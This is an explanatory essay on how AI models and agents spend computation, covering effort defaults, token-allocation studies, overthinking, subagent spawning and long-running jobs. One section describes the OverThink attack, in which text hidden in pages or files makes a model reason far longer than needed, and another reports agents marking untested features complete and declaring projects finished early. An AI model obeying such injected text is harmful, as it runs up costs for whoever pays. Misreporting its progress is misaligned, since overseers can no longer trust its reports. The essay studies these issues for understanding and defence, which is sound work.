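Most people never change these settings, so the vendor's default determines how much computation they get. In early 2026, Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code, its coding tool, and reversed the change a month later. The company gives its account in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

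Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February with high effort as the default. Some users complained that the model used too many tokens and occasionally thought for so long that the tool seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much shorter waits on most tasks. It also made users' allowances last longer. On March 4, Anthropic made medium the default and explained the change in a message inside the tool.

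Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices at startup and a more visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium. On April 7, it restored high effort as the default and called the earlier switch to medium "the wrong tradeoff". Users had said they would rather start with higher intelligence and lower the effort themselves for simple tasks.

A small drop in the average success rate can mean a large drop for some users. Suppose 90% of tasks are easy, and the model completes 95% of them at either high or medium effort, but it completes 60% of the hard tasks at high effort and 40% at medium. Switching from high to medium lowers the average by only two percentage points, from 91.5% to 89.5%, but a user with only hard tasks sees a drop of 20 points. A user who asks for one-line edits would mostly notice the shorter wait.

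The loudest complaints came from people with hard tasks. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an analysis apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, who called Claude "unusable for complex engineering tasks". She found that Claude had previously read several files before making a change, but now edited more directly and made more mistakes. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that she had probably misread some of the data, because Anthropic had hidden the full reasoning without reducing it.

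The default can't account for all of the complaints. Laurenzo's analysis puts the start of the shift in late February, before the default changed. A Microsoft researcher, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, found the tool sloppy even with effort set to max. Anthropic also found two unrelated faults. From March 26 to April 10, a bug made Claude Code repeatedly discard the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. From April 16 to 20, an instruction to keep replies short lowered the score on one of Anthropic's tests by 3%. Neither account separates the effect of the default from the effects of these faults.

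It is also hard to tell why most users stayed on medium. They may have been satisfied with it, missed the notices, or not known what the setting did. On April 14, Nolan reported that subscribers to the Pro versions of Claude's desktop app and of Cowork, another Anthropic product, could not change the default.

Some users and competitors suspected that Anthropic had lowered effort because it was short of computing capacity. Anthropic denied degrading its models to cope with demand, and Cherny said the change was a response to users who found that Claude used too many tokens. Lower effort reduces both the tokens counted against a user's allowance and the computation Anthropic has to supply, so the change is consistent with either explanation.

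Hallie, writing three months later, defines the default as the level at which Claude's token use matches what most people would want to spend on a task. Anthropic still has to judge what most people want, and its judgement differs between models. In its API, Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 default to medium effort and its other models default to high. A developer who moves from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without setting a level therefore drops from high to medium, and has to test both to see how the change affects cost and quality.

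## How well models judge the effort a task needs

A vendor or user can set an effort level, but the model still determines how much work it does on each request. It judges this well if it uses each unit of computation where it improves the result most. A model can use few tokens, or use more tokens on harder questions, and still judge poorly.

Suppose a model has 6,000 tokens in total for an exam with three questions. It earns a question's points only if it spends at least as many tokens as that question needs.

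| Question | Points | Tokens needed | Points per thousand tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5,000 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 10 | 3,000 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 6 | 2,000 | 3.0 |

The model could divide its tokens in several ways:

| Policy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work in order | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 2 |
| Share tokens in proportion to difficulty | 3,000 | 1,800 | 1,200 | 0 |
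| Share tokens equally | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 6 |
| Answer only the cheapest question | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 6 |
| Best allocation | 0 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 16 |

The best allocation skips the hardest question. Dividing the budget among the questions according to their difficulty scores nothing, because no question gets enough computation. The policy that uses the least computation spends only a third of the budget, but it misses ten points that the model could have earned within the budget.

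### Rationing tokens across an exam

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven models exams of this kind. The researchers drew questions from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level maths problems, leaving out the hardest, and built 50 exams at each of three lengths (5, 10 and 20 questions). In the prompt, they gave the model every question with its point value, stated a total budget of reasoning tokens and told it to maximise its score. The model could skip questions, reorder them or return to them. Software ended the reasoning when the budget ran out, and the model then gave its answers in a separate step that did not count towards the budget.

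Five of the seven models were open models with 7 to 32 billion weights, from the Qwen3 family and a family trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The other two were the larger DeepSeek-V4 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Pro. The researchers split each reasoning text at the question labels to count the tokens each question received. These counts are approximate because a model can mention one question while working on another. The researchers then calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, between the number of tokens each question received and three of its properties.

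| Tokens spent, compared with | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Models spent fewer tokens on later questions, and this effect grew with the length of the exam. Point values made almost no difference. Models also tended to work on the questions in the order they appeared on the page, with an average correlation of 0.68.

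To compare these choices with a good allocation, Fan and colleagues had each model solve every question separately, with up to 40,960 tokens for each. They valued each question at its points divided by the tokens used, or zero if the answer was wrong. They then measured what share of the questions a model worked on in the exam were among those with the highest values. In the three-question example, a model that works in order spends tokens on questions 1 and 2, but the two best choices are 2 and 3. The overlap is one half, below the two thirds that choosing two questions at random would average.

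On ten-question exams with random point values, the average overlap was 59%, the same as for random choice, while the overlap with the earliest questions was 76%. About a third of the reasoning tokens went to questions that the same model had answered wrongly in a solo attempt. The comparison uses one such attempt per question, so it may be wrong about individual questions, but that wouldn't explain why position predicted the choice so much better than value did.

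The models also worked on a smaller share of the questions in longer exams. The five smaller models did substantial work on 80% of the questions when there were 5 and on 40% when there were 20. Some of this decline is unavoidable when more questions share the same token budget. Comparing the model's allocation with an equal split, in which it answers each question separately with the same number of tokens, is a better test. With 5 questions, the models scored an average of 2.6 percentage points higher when they divided the budget themselves. With 10 questions the difference was close to zero, and with 20 all seven models did worse than with the equal split, by an average of 5 points. The equal split had another advantage, because a model that sees one question at a time can't confuse it with the others.

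Fan and colleagues describe the models as greedy sequential solvers that respond to difficulty only after they have started on a question. A model in the middle of a hard problem keeps going, which looks like allocating more effort to hard problems, but this effect weakens as the budget tightens. They argue that the effect should have held steady or grown if the model had planned in advance to spend more on hard questions. They did not test what causes the behaviour. Training is one possible cause, since most of the length rewards described earlier score one problem at a time and never require a model to save tokens on one problem for use on another.

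A prompt telling the models to plan their use of computation raised the share of questions that the five smaller models worked on in the longest exams from 40% to 54%. They still worked mostly in the order on the page and gave no more weight to point values. In another test, the easiest questions carried the most points but came last. The two DeepSeek-V4 models still worked largely in order and scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower than when the easy questions came first. The smaller models' scores mostly held steady, and the largest Qwen3 model tended to start from the later questions, so some models can reorder their work.

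The researchers repeated the experiment with four of the models, asking them to predict the output of short Python programs. The budget of 3,000 tokens covered about three typical questions. The models solved the questions almost exactly in the order they appeared on the page (a correlation of 0.99), and their effort on each question was again unrelated to its point value.

### Planning before any work begins

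A model might allocate tokens better if it had to commit to a plan first. *TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) gave models about 30 problems at a time and a budget of half the tokens they had used when they attempted all of them earlier. Each model had to list the problems it would attempt, in order, and assign tokens to each. The researchers scored these plans against the model's earlier attempts, on a scale where 0 matches a random order and 1 matches a planner that knows in advance how many tokens each problem needs and whether the model will solve it.

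Across 20 models, ten of them tested both with and without extended reasoning, the average score was 0.10 when the token numbers were advisory and −0.60 when they were binding. Under the binding rule, a problem earned no credit if the plan gave it fewer tokens than the model had used on it before. This rule is harsh because plans are compared with a random order, which requires no forecasts. But the models' token numbers were also poor. Replacing them with equal shares for the chosen problems closed 57% of the gap between the two scores, and giving each problem its recorded token use plus 20% closed 89%.

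Extended reasoning did help with one part of planning, which was identifying questions to skip. When the researchers mixed in science questions that had no answer, models left out an average of 26% of them without extended reasoning and 47% with it. Skipping an unanswerable question saves all the tokens a model would have used on it, but even with extended reasoning the models still planned to spend tokens on about half of these questions.

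### Overthinking and underthinking

On a single question, a model can reason too much or too little. It overthinks when it keeps reasoning after the reasoning has stopped improving the answer. It underthinks when it stops too soon, or drops a promising line of reasoning before working it through.

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, measured how far six open models reason past the best stopping point. They cut each chain of reasoning at many points, had the model answer 16 times from each, and found the earliest point with the highest accuracy. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after that point, and accuracy was 9 percentage points lower by the end of the chain.

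The second figure probably overstates the harm, because the researchers picked the best point after seeing the results. If a model had a 50% chance of being right at each of 32 points, and 16 answers were sampled at each, the highest measured accuracy would typically be about 75% by luck alone. The end of the chain would then seem about 25 percentage points worse, although nothing had changed.

A larger share of wasted tokens also doesn't always mean a larger loss of accuracy. On MATH-500, 79% of the tokens came after the best stopping point, but accuracy fell by less than 2 points. On the GPQA science questions, 61% came after it, and accuracy fell by 17 points. A long chain of reasoning on an easy maths problem mostly wastes money, while on a hard science question it may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

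Underthinking is harder to measure because it requires showing that an abandoned approach would have worked. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which wrong answers contained 225% more tokens than right ones and 418% more switches between approaches. A model can therefore produce a long answer and still underthink, by starting many approaches and finishing none. However, hard questions may cause both the switching and the errors, so these figures don't prove that persistence would have helped.

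Agents also use more computation than they need. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 real software problems. When each model's four runs on a problem were ranked by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. Models also generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. Some were much slower than others to give up. GPT-5 used less than half a million extra tokens on the failed problems, while Kimi K2 used about two million extra.

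Higher effort settings raise spending on tasks that don't need it. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon et al., 2026) examined tasks that a model solved at every effort level. On one set of software problems, such a task cost GPT-5.6 Sol an average of $0.27 at the lowest level and $1.24 at the highest. On a test of command-line work, the average cost for Claude Sonnet 5 tripled between low and "xhigh". The Claude result seems to conflict with Hallie's statement that Claude generally doesn't use extra tokens on simple tasks at high effort, unless tasks solved at every level don't count as simple.

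### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Models do worse on some tasks the longer they reason, a pattern called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* searched for such tasks. In one, the prompt tells the model that it has an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits it has. Claude Opus 4 answered correctly almost every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% of the time when it reasoned at length. Its reasoning kept returning to the irrelevant numbers. In another task, models had to estimate grades from data that included misleading features, and some relied more on those features when they reasoned longer. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt largely corrected this.

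The study used two methods, which support different conclusions. In the first, the prompt asked for more or less reasoning, so a drop in accuracy with longer reasoning is evidence that the extra length did harm. In the second, the model chose its own length, and the researchers compared its shorter and longer answers to the same question. When the prompt contained five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its reasoning got longer under the second method, but it did not fall under the first. For that model, long reasoning may be a sign of confusion rather than its cause. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that another model's longer answers were also less often right, and suggests that the model writes more when it is uncertain.

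Inverse scaling does not occur on every task. The 2025 study found none on standard arithmetic tests, and OpenAI's o3 was largely unaffected by the irrelevant probabilities when the prompt set the amount of reasoning. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) also compared answers with shorter and longer reasoning, using other tests. When the tests included distracting material, longer reasoning went with lower accuracy on every test and for every model. Without that material, accuracy was lower on some tests and higher on others. Agents often read irrelevant text in search results and files, so the tests with distracting material may be closer to ordinary use than clean exam questions are.

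For newer models, the effect of higher effort depends on the model as well as the task. *CaveBench* (2026) tested physical reasoning from images on the same 200 questions at low and high effort. High effort raised the score of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% and lowered that of Google's Gemini from 15.5% to 8.0%. Sol's score also fell on one kind of apparatus, from 70% to 50%, but that is a difference of only two answers out of ten.

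Extra effort often makes little difference. On the visual puzzles in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), switching GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to "xhigh" made each question nearly a hundred times as expensive and raised accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6%. Spending 31 times as much on Claude Fable 5 did not improve its accuracy. According to the study, the models failed to extract the right details from the image, and further reasoning could not supply them. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a test of choosing the right meaning of a word, changing the effort level changed the scores of three recent models by about a point or less, and Claude Sonnet 5 did slightly worse at the higher levels. A flat result can also mean that the test is too easy. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 earned full marks on two programming tasks at all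 five effort levels, so more effort could not raise its score.

A single task that a model solves at low effort but fails at high effort is weaker evidence of inverse scaling than it appears. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol from "high" to "xhigh" on 89 command-line tasks, it solved five that it had failed before and failed eight that it had solved. They ran each of these tasks only once per level, and in repeated runs on another test, such reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance.

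Training can change how reasoning length affects accuracy. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), an audio model's accuracy before training fell sharply as its reasoning got longer. After training that rewarded the reasoning as well as the answer, accuracy rose with length up to a peak. The best version peaked at about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning, so the result may not apply to models that write thousands of tokens.

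### Choosing an effort level and forecasting the cost

A model that knew how much work a task needed could choose its own effort level. Sun and colleagues let models choose a level based only on the task description, and found no consistent advantage over assigning levels at random. Small models trained to make this kind of choice have done better, as in the experiment by Kassenaar and colleagues, where the choice was among three reasoning modes.

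A simple rule that needed no forecast matched or beat always using the highest level for all eight models. The system tried each task at the lowest level and repeated it at the highest only if the first result failed an outside check. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on the command-line tasks rose from 83.0% to 88.6%, and its cost fell by 17.4%. Part of the gain comes from having a second attempt, and many real tasks have no reliable check.

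A related skill is predicting how many tokens a task will use. Bai and colleagues had agents inspect the code for a software problem and predict their own token use before starting work on it. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, and every model tended to underestimate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the best predictions, which cost about a third as much as the task itself, while predictions by two older Claude models cost more than twice as much as the task.

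On average, the most expensive of four runs on the same problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest, so no forecast could be exact. Human experts' time estimates are also an unreliable guide. About 7% of the problems that they expected a developer to fix within 15 minutes took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. An agent can still use a rough forecast to warn a user that a job is likely to be expensive.

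Outside predictors have done better on single questions. *Scout Before You Route* (2026) runs a question through a small model and uses that model's internal activity to predict whether a larger one will succeed and how many tokens it will use. A router that chose models using these predictions spent less for the same accuracy on eight of nine sets of questions. Like AERA, which uses a separate network to decide whether to generate more answers, this method relies on a specialised predictor to make the judgement for the model. Some of the information needed for good allocation is therefore available before the work starts, even though models use it poorly when asked to plan. An agent's costs also depend on what it finds along the way, so *TokenCast* (2026) treats updating a forecast during a run as a separate problem from making one beforehand.

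### Text that makes a model overspend

Attackers can exploit a model's tendency to give irrelevant material too much attention. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) showed in *OverThink* that text hidden in a web page, document or code file can make a model reason far longer than the user's request requires. The user is unlikely to notice, because the model still answers correctly and vendors often hide its reasoning.

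A company that offers a chatbot free or for a flat fee would pay for the extra reasoning itself, while its customers would notice at most a slower reply. In the experiments, the attack increased the number of reasoning tokens about tenfold on some tests of answering questions from supplied text, and 46-fold on one. It also worked on coding agents, where the increase was more than tenfold in the worst cases. Attacks through images worked too, but to a lesser extent.

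These figures come from attacks that the researchers designed to make models use as much computation as possible, and don't show how common such attacks are in practice. Several other groups have since built slowdown attacks. According to Kumar and colleagues, most of these need more access to the model, many trial requests or visibly distorted text. Some inputs have a similar effect without any attacker. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning models kept repeating their reasoning on questions that lacked a necessary fact, when they should have declined to answer.

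Kumar and colleagues tried several defences and found that they were largely ineffective or made the model worse at ordinary tasks. A hard limit on tokens caps the loss on each request but may cut off the answer. The payer can also watch for unusual bills. A 46-fold increase would stand out, but a doubling could look like normal variation, since the cost of an agent's runs on the same problem varies by that much even without an attack.

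## Starting subagents and long-running jobs

An agent can start other agents, or launch a job that keeps running after the agent has replied. Both begin with a tool call that may be short. If a model writes a total of 2,000 tokens of instructions for ten subagents and each subagent uses 50,000 tokens, the subagents use 500,000 tokens, 250 times as many as the model wrote.

### What counts as spawning

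Spawning means an agent starts a subagent during its own work. The orchestrator, the agent that divides the task, writes a tool call containing instructions. The scaffolding opens a new context, inserts the instructions and runs a model there until it finishes. The orchestrator then receives the result, usually a short report, without the subagent's full reasoning.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) gives the example of a request to identify all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. A system could handle it in four ways:

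| Arrangement | How it handles the request | What sets the number of agents or attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls | One agent searches for one company after another | There is only one agent |
| Sampling several answers | Software puts the whole question to the model ten times and combines the ten lists | The developer's setting, or a stopping rule |
| Fixed workflow | A script starts one agent for each company on a list | The script |
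| Spawning | The lead agent divides up the companies and writes instructions for each subagent | The lead agent's output |

A web search takes roughly the same amount of computation each time, but a subagent sets how long it reasons and how many tools it calls. The amount of computation a spawning call will use is therefore unknown when the orchestrator makes the call. Spawning also differs from sampling, where the attempts are interchangeable because they all get the same question. If ten subagents each research different companies and one fails, its companies are missing from the answer.

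### Five decisions and a missing comparison

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys how developers train systems of this kind. An orchestration trace records which agent started which, what they told each other, what tools they used and how their results were combined. It forms a graph because the work branches when an agent spawns others and rejoins when they report back.

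Zhang divides orchestration into five decisions: whether and when to spawn subagents, whom to delegate to, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. A mistake in one decision can waste the computation allocated in another. For example, a lead agent in Anthropic's system gave its subagents a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage. One looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Spawning three agents may have been reasonable, but the instructions did not divide the work.

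Zhang surveyed 84 works from the period up to May 4, 2026, and found none that explicitly trained the decision to stop. The systems stopped when an outside check accepted the answer or when they reached a fixed number of steps. Zhang suggests rewarding the orchestrator for weighing the expected gain from one more step against the resources it would use, which is the value of computation again. An orchestrator trained only on its final results may still learn something about when to stop, since it has to answer at some point, but its reward isn't specific to that decision.

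The decision to spawn is hard to train for another reason. The developer would like to know

E[reward | history so far, spawn] − E[reward | history so far, do not spawn]

but each run contains only one of the two branches. Once the orchestrator has started its subagents, nobody observes what it would have achieved alone. Comparing runs that spawned with runs that did not can give the wrong answer. Suppose an orchestrator spawns on hard tasks and succeeds on 50% of them, and works alone on easy tasks and succeeds on 90%. The records seem to show that spawning lowers success by 40 percentage points. If the orchestrator would have solved only 20% of the hard tasks alone, spawning actually raised its success on them by 30 points.

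Zhang's claim is conditional. A developer can't identify the effect from ordinary runs unless both branches occur often enough from the same history, or the developer makes further assumptions. In reinforcement learning, attempts at the same task start from the same history, so some may spawn at that point while others don't. Later in a run, two attempts rarely have the same history. The comparison is also impossible if every attempt makes the same choice, as in the mode collapse that Kassenaar and colleagues encountered. A developer could save the state at the decision and run both branches from there, but this requires computation for both.

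None of the methods in Zhang's survey for deciding when to spawn subagents estimates what would have happened under the choice not taken. Among these methods, AgentSpawn estimates how complex the task is and spawns when the estimate is high, while HALO searches over possible plans. Moonshot AI used rewards that encourage the orchestrator to try spawning.

### How Moonshot AI trained an orchestrator

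*Kimi K2.5* calls its method parallel-agent reinforcement learning. The orchestrator has tools for creating a subagent and assigning it a task, and learns when to use them from the rewards its attempts receive. The subagents run on earlier, frozen versions of the model, which training does not change. The orchestrator receives their reports just as it would receive a web page.

The team froze the subagents because a final score doesn't show which agents did well. Several subagents may fail in a run that gets the right answer, and all but one may succeed in a run that gets it wrong, so training them all on that score would reward some bad work and penalise some good work. Each agent would also have to adapt to others that were changing at the same time. With the subagents frozen, training credits or blames only the orchestrator's decisions, but the subagents can't get better at their own tasks.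 To save computation, the team began with small models as subagents and moved to larger ones later.

The reward for an attempt is

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The first term, r_parallel, rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, and r_finish rewards it for the share of subagents that complete their assignments. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much these two auxiliary rewards count. The last term, r_perf, measures how well the system completed the task.

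Each auxiliary reward addresses a particular failure. In serial collapse, the orchestrator settles into doing everything with a single agent. This can happen early in training because an orchestrator that hasn't learned to divide tasks does worse when it tries, so training discourages further attempts. In spurious parallelism, the orchestrator starts many subagents without dividing the task meaningfully, because starting more of them raises its reward. The following table uses invented scores and sets both weights to 0.3 when they apply.

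| Behaviour early in training | r_perf | r_parallel | r_finish | Reward for the task only | With r_parallel | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Divides the task into five real parts | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Starts 50 subagents with no real division | 0.45 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

With only the task reward, working alone scores highest, so the orchestrator never gets the practice that would make dividing the work worthwhile. Adding r_parallel makes starting the 50 pointless subagents score highest. When r_finish is added as well, the real division of the work scores highest.

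If the auxiliary rewards stayed in place, an orchestrator could keep earning them by dividing tasks that one agent handles better, and it could raise r_finish by assigning trivial work that every subagent is sure to complete. Moonshot AI therefore gradually reduced both weights to zero during training, so that by the end only the result of the task earned reward. If the five-part division in the table has improved from 0.50 to 0.75 by then, it beats working alone without any bonus. Zhang notes that the public report does not give the schedule, and that removing the rewards abruptly could bring back serial collapse.

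Zhang describes r_parallel as a reward for speedup over a single agent, but Moonshot AI's own report describes it as an instantiation reward, which an orchestrator earns by creating subagents whether or not they save time. Moonshot AI's description better explains why the team needed r_finish to prevent spurious parallelism.

The training tasks also encouraged the model to divide its work. Some required searching many independent sources, and others required several lines of reasoning that came together only at the end. The team also included long-document analysis and large-scale file downloads. A single agent would have struggled to finish these tasks within the limits on steps and tool calls. The prompts contained no instructions to work in parallel, but the team chose tasks that favored it. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose gradually during training.

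### Critical steps measure delay

Moonshot AI limited the length of attempts by counting critical steps, the steps on the longest chain of work that has to happen in sequence. A run consists of stages. In each stage t, the orchestrator takes S_main steps, usually one, and may start a group of subagents that run at the same time. Subagent i in that group takes S_sub,i steps. The stage lasts as long as its slowest subagent, so

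critical steps = Σₜ ( S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t) )

If the orchestrator takes one step and then starts 100 subagents that take 40 steps each, the run has 1 + 40 = 41 critical steps. The total number of steps is 1 + 100 × 40 = 4,001. Other ways of doing the same job give different combinations:

| Plan | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does all the work | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 100 subagents take 40 steps each | 41 | 4,001 |
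| As above, but one subagent takes 200 steps | 201 | 4,161 |
| 200 subagents take 20 steps each | 21 | 4,001 |
| 1,000 subagents take 40 steps each, and 900 of them repeat work | 41 | 40,001 |

Plans that divide the work evenly do better on this measure. One slow subagent makes the run almost five times as long while adding only 4% to the total work. But the last plan does ten times as much work as the second and has the same number of critical steps. Zhang describes the measure as penalising this kind of padding. Under the formula, padding brings no benefit, but it is penalised only if one of the extra subagents is the slowest. An orchestrator judged by critical steps therefore has a reason to reduce waiting time but not total computation.

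The formula also counts every step equally, although one may be a two-second search and another a twenty-minute build. And it assumes that all the subagents run at once, which depends on how much hardware the provider makes available.

On tasks that required finding many items through broad searches, Kimi K2.5's swarm of agents finished up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and item-level F1 rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. F1 combines the share of returned items that are correct with the share of correct items that were found, so a system can't score well by returning only a few safe items or a long list of guesses.

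The worked example cuts 4,000 steps to 41, almost a hundredfold reduction. The measured reduction is far smaller, probably because some parts of real tasks have to wait for others and subagents finish at different times. Neither result shows whether the swarm would do better than a single agent that could use the same total computation. Moonshot AI tells customers in *Agent Swarm Capabilities* that a swarm task uses several times the credit of a regular agent task.

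Kimi K2.5 could run up to 100 subagents and 1,500 steps on a task. Moonshot AI raised these limits to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps with Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026. A task that reached both new limits would average about 13 steps per subagent. Zhang treats the later figures as a description of the product, not as evidence that the company trained the orchestrator at that scale. Zhang also notes that researchers know little about how an orchestrator trained with one size of team performs with another.

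In one of Moonshot AI's examples, the user asks for the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches. The company's description puts the number of subagents at 100 in one place and 300 in another. The work could plausibly be divided either way, and the user's request doesn't determine which the system will choose.

Training at this scale takes a lot of computation. If a method makes eight attempts at each training task and each attempt takes 1,500 steps, one task requires 12,000 steps before the model learns anything from it. Most academic experiments in Zhang's survey used runs of 10 to 100 steps. Kimi K2.5 is the only commercial system in the survey whose developer says publicly that it trained the orchestrator by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can both run agents in parallel, but the companies don't disclose in their public documents whether they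 trained for that ability.

### Spawning guided by a prompt

A developer can also tell the model in the prompt when to start subagents. Anthropic did this for Research, a feature in which a lead agent plans an investigation and starts subagents to search for information. In the June 2025 version, the lead agent was Claude Opus 4 and the subagents were Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model.

Anthropic reports that agents in early versions started 50 subagents for simple queries, searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, and distracted each other with too many updates. It concluded that agents have trouble judging how much effort a task deserves, so it wrote rules into the prompt. Under these rules, simple fact-finding needs one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison may need two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research may need more than ten subagents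 with clearly divided responsibilities.

Without the rules, 50 subagents making just three calls each would use 150 tool calls on a simple query, at least 15 times what the rules allow. The rules are only advisory, though, and the lead agent still has to recognise which kind of query it has. Anthropic says the guidelines help prevent overinvestment in simple queries, but gives no figures for how often the agents started too many subagents before and after the change.

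Anthropic also told the lead agent to give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. Starting three to five subagents at once, each using several tools in parallel, cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries. But the lead agent had to wait for the whole group to finish before continuing, so it couldn't redirect a subagent that had gone wrong, and one slow search could delay everything else.

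Some orchestrators get less detailed instructions. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026) used a team of agents to translate a theorem from quantum physics into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The orchestrator could start a proof writer, a scout that searched Lean's library, a simplifier, and an agent that kept the "blueprint", a readable outline of the proof, consistent with the code. An automated reviewer examined every proposed change, whether or not the orchestrator asked for a review, so the system combined spawning with a fixed workflow.

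The orchestrator gave each subagent a role, instructions, background notes and files to work on. Subagents could not see the orchestrator's conversation. The paper attributes the choice between an expensive model and a cheaper one for each subagent to the orchestrator in one place and to the human supervisor in another.

Lu and colleagues describe three recurring patterns in how the orchestrator used subagents. It sent three to five subagents to work on separate files in parallel. It sent a scout that used little computation to look for useful results before starting a proof writer that used much more. It also alternated between agents that found faults and agents that repaired them. They write that the orchestrator arrived at these patterns on its own, without enforcement or hints.

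The orchestrator's published prompt weakens that claim. It includes the first two patterns as instructions: delegate independent lemmas (intermediate results) in parallel, and always search the library before delegating proof work. The orchestrator may have developed these habits before the researchers wrote them into the prompt, but the published material doesn't establish the order. The supervisor also created the specialised roles, including the scout, as bottlenecks appeared.

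In the project's cost records, a scout run cost $4 on average and a proof writer run $8, so scouting pays for itself if every two scout runs prevent one wasted proof run. The scout's notes can also serve several later proof writers, which makes scouting easier to justify. Coordination was the largest expense, with the orchestrator accounting for 43% of the recorded cost and the proof writer for 37%. Each orchestrator run cost $40 on average because it carried a large context.

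### Saved state and resumption

A long-running job is work that an agent starts and that continues after the turn or session in which someone requested it. Building a large program may take days, but a model's context can hold only a limited amount of text. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift.

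The remedy is saved state, information stored outside the model's context so that a later session can continue the work. In Anthropic's setup, an initializer agent runs in the first session and breaks the product's specification into a list of tasks. According to Public Notes' *TL;DR*, a summary of the post, the agent also starts a progress log, writes a script that sets up the programming environment, and records a first version of the project in git, a program that keeps a history of files. In later sessions, a coding agent implements one feature at a time and leaves its results for the next session.

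Another summary, also titled *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, lists failures Anthropic observed. Some agents tried to do too much at once and ran out of context halfway, leaving broken code with no explanation. Others saw progress from earlier sessions and wrongly declared the project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them end to end.

Declaring the project finished too early is a failure of the halting rule. Suppose the specification calls for 30 features and earlier sessions have built 12. A new session that sees only a program that runs may declare the project finished. Reading the task list can prevent this by showing that 18 features remain, but only if the list is accurate. If an earlier session marked features as done without testing them properly, a later one may still stop too early.

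A model can also stop early because it is nearing its context limit. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to do this, and that the company added context resets to the scaffolding in response. It presents the resets as an example of a fix for a weakness that a better model may not have, so developers have to retest such fixes with each new model.

An orchestrator's saved state has to record the work that other agents are still doing. In Lu and colleagues' system, the software condenses the older part of the orchestrator's conversation when the context is nearly full, then gives the orchestrator a summary of the subagents still running, any background computations and the current task list. Without that summary, the orchestrator might start the same work again.

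The agents kept knowledge that had to last longer in files. Over the project, they accumulated about 450 files on progress, failed approaches, counterexamples and useful techniques. Up to ten could be "pinned", and every agent had instructions to consult those at the start of a session. Anthropic's Research system does something similar on a smaller scale. Its lead agent saves its plan at the beginning, because the system cuts off the context once it exceeds 200,000 tokens.

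Saved state also protects a job against errors. If a ten-hour job fails after nine hours and has to start again, it takes 19 hours. If the software saves a checkpoint every hour, the failure adds at most one hour. For this reason, Anthropic built its research system to resume from the point of failure, combining regular checkpoints with automatic retries. The company also has to keep old versions of its software running during an update, since the change could otherwise break agents in the middle of a task.

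### When a session ends but the job does not

In a long-running job, outside software can start a new session each time the last one ends, so the work can continue after the model decides to stop. Anthropic describes one such method, nicknamed "Ralph Wiggum", in which developers use hooks or scripts to keep an agent going. A schedule can have the same effect. If a program starts an agent every hour to look for failed tests and each session uses 50,000 tokens, the job uses 1.2 million tokens a day. A limit on each session doesn't limit that total, and even a session that finds nothing to do uses tokens to check.

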